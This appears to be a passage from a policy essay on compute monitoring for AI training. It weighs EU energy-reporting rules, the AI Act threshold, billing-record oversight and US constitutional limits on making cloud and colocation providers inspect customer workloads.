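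The Commission's 2024 regulation requires operators to report a site's total energy use, the share that goes to computing equipment, water use, renewable energy and waste heat, among other figures. They must also report server and storage capacity and the amount of data entering and leaving the site. They don't have to report who the tenants are, which of them use GPUs, or whether anyone is training a model.

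The site's operator must report, so a colocation tenant files nothing under this regulation. Equinix can supply the energy figures from its own meters but would have to get server details from its tenants, which is why DIGITALEUROPE wanted more time for colocation operators. Traffic is also difficult to report, because Equinix installs cross-connects without measuring what passes through them. A cloud company that owns both the building and the servers would already have most of these figures.

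Even accurate reports would reveal very little about a training run. A site running 20 megawatts of computing equipment all year would use about 175 gigawatt-hours. The example run would account for at most 9.0 gigawatt-hours, or about 5 per cent, and the annual figure wouldn't show its 72 days separately. The Commission also keeps the figures for individual sites confidential and publishes only national and EU totals.

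The EU AI Act sets a threshold for training computation, 10²⁵ FLOP, but puts the duty on the company that offers the model. A developer can't avoid that duty by moving from SageMaker to its own machines at Equinix. After such a move, though, the regulator depends on the developer's figures unless it can get the operator's records for comparison.

### How much should an operator have to find out?

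Heim and colleagues think governments can learn a lot from billing records, which providers already keep and customers can't easily alter. A large run will normally leave such records wherever the developer rents its machines. A regulator that noticed an unusually large order could ask the developer to explain it. The provider wouldn't have to open any files, and small customers would rarely attract attention.

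In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) accepts most of this. She thinks the US Constitution probably allows the government to require reports of usage and transaction data, but she objects to laws that would make providers look inside customers' work, especially if customers have encrypted it.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and a private company can count as the government's agent if it searches mainly on the government's behalf. Lu compares compute monitoring to the detection of child sexual abuse images. American law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google wasn't a government agent when it scanned files, because no law had compelled the scan. A law that required AWS to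 inspect training data would be much harder to defend under the Fourth Amendment.

Customers would also have to show that they reasonably expected privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the telephone numbers a person dials aren't protected, because the caller gives them to the telephone company. Lu expects the same reasoning to apply to the amount of computing a customer buys. She thinks encrypted training data is different because the customer has deliberately locked it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create this protection by itself, any more than writing in a foreign language can. The courts haven't settled the question for data stored in the cloud.

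The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. Courts usually allow mandatory reports of plain commercial facts if they aren't too burdensome, so a report that a customer used 7.08 million chip-hours should be acceptable, but a report on whether a model could help with cyberattacks would involve the provider's opinion. Lu argues that requiring the provider to write software to break its own encryption would force it to express a view on privacy that it rejects. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts resolved it.

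Lu's objection is most persuasive when a law depends on facts that high-level records can't show. The 2024 proposal defined reportable models partly by what they could do, such as finding software vulnerabilities, which a GPU invoice doesn't reveal. Providers that risked penalties for missing a dangerous model would have a reason to search further than the text strictly required.

Lu nevertheless believes that the proposal wouldn't have turned providers into government agents, because it covered only what they knew and didn't require them to scan. That view may be too generous, since each provider would have had to describe to the department the tools it used "to detect a training run" of the kind covered. The proposal would also have let the department check providers' compliance and recommend changes. But the department meant to publish technical conditions for deciding which models counted.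 If it had used a simple computing threshold, providers might never have had to judge a model's abilities.

A voluntary scheme would raise fewer of these problems. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. The bill would help a provider that already suspected misuse and wanted permission to report it, but it wouldn't give AWS any new information about a virtual machine.

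Compelled access would cause the most trouble for virtual machines and bare metal. AWS says it has removed its own ability to read the memory of EC2 machines, so it would have to build a new means of access, and Lu's free-speech argument is about being forced to do that. Oracle hands over its bare-metal servers empty, so it would have to put software on them. On SageMaker, AWS already decrypts the data to run the job, so it might not need to break any encryption. Customers could still object that the government was using AWS to search their files.

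The free-speech argument hardly applies to colocation, because Equinix has no software on its customers' servers to rewrite. But a law that made Equinix open a customer's cage and inspect the machines would look much like an ordinary physical search. Equinix's power readings are probably closer to the telephone company's records, since it takes them with its own equipment to run the site and bill for power.

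GPU counters on a virtual machine are a harder case. They contain no code or data, so they resemble the usage figures that Lu would allow. But AWS would have to require a monitoring program inside an operating system that the customer controls to collect them reliably. A court might give more weight to that intrusion than to how little the readings disclose.

The Fourth Amendment may also offer less protection to the customers whom the 2024 proposal targeted. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't cover a search of a foreign national's property in Mexico. It isn't clear how far that ruling would apply to a foreign developer whose data is on American servers rather than abroad. The free-speech argument doesn't depend on the customer's rights, because it relies on those of the American provider.

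Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures of computing use, though she acknowledges that regulators would then learn less. She also suggests chips that could report how much computation they had done, and where, without revealing the customer's data. On a virtual machine, such a chip could supply the operation count that AWS lacks. It could also supply the count in a colocation cage, but the developer would have to send it to the regulator or let Equinix collect it.
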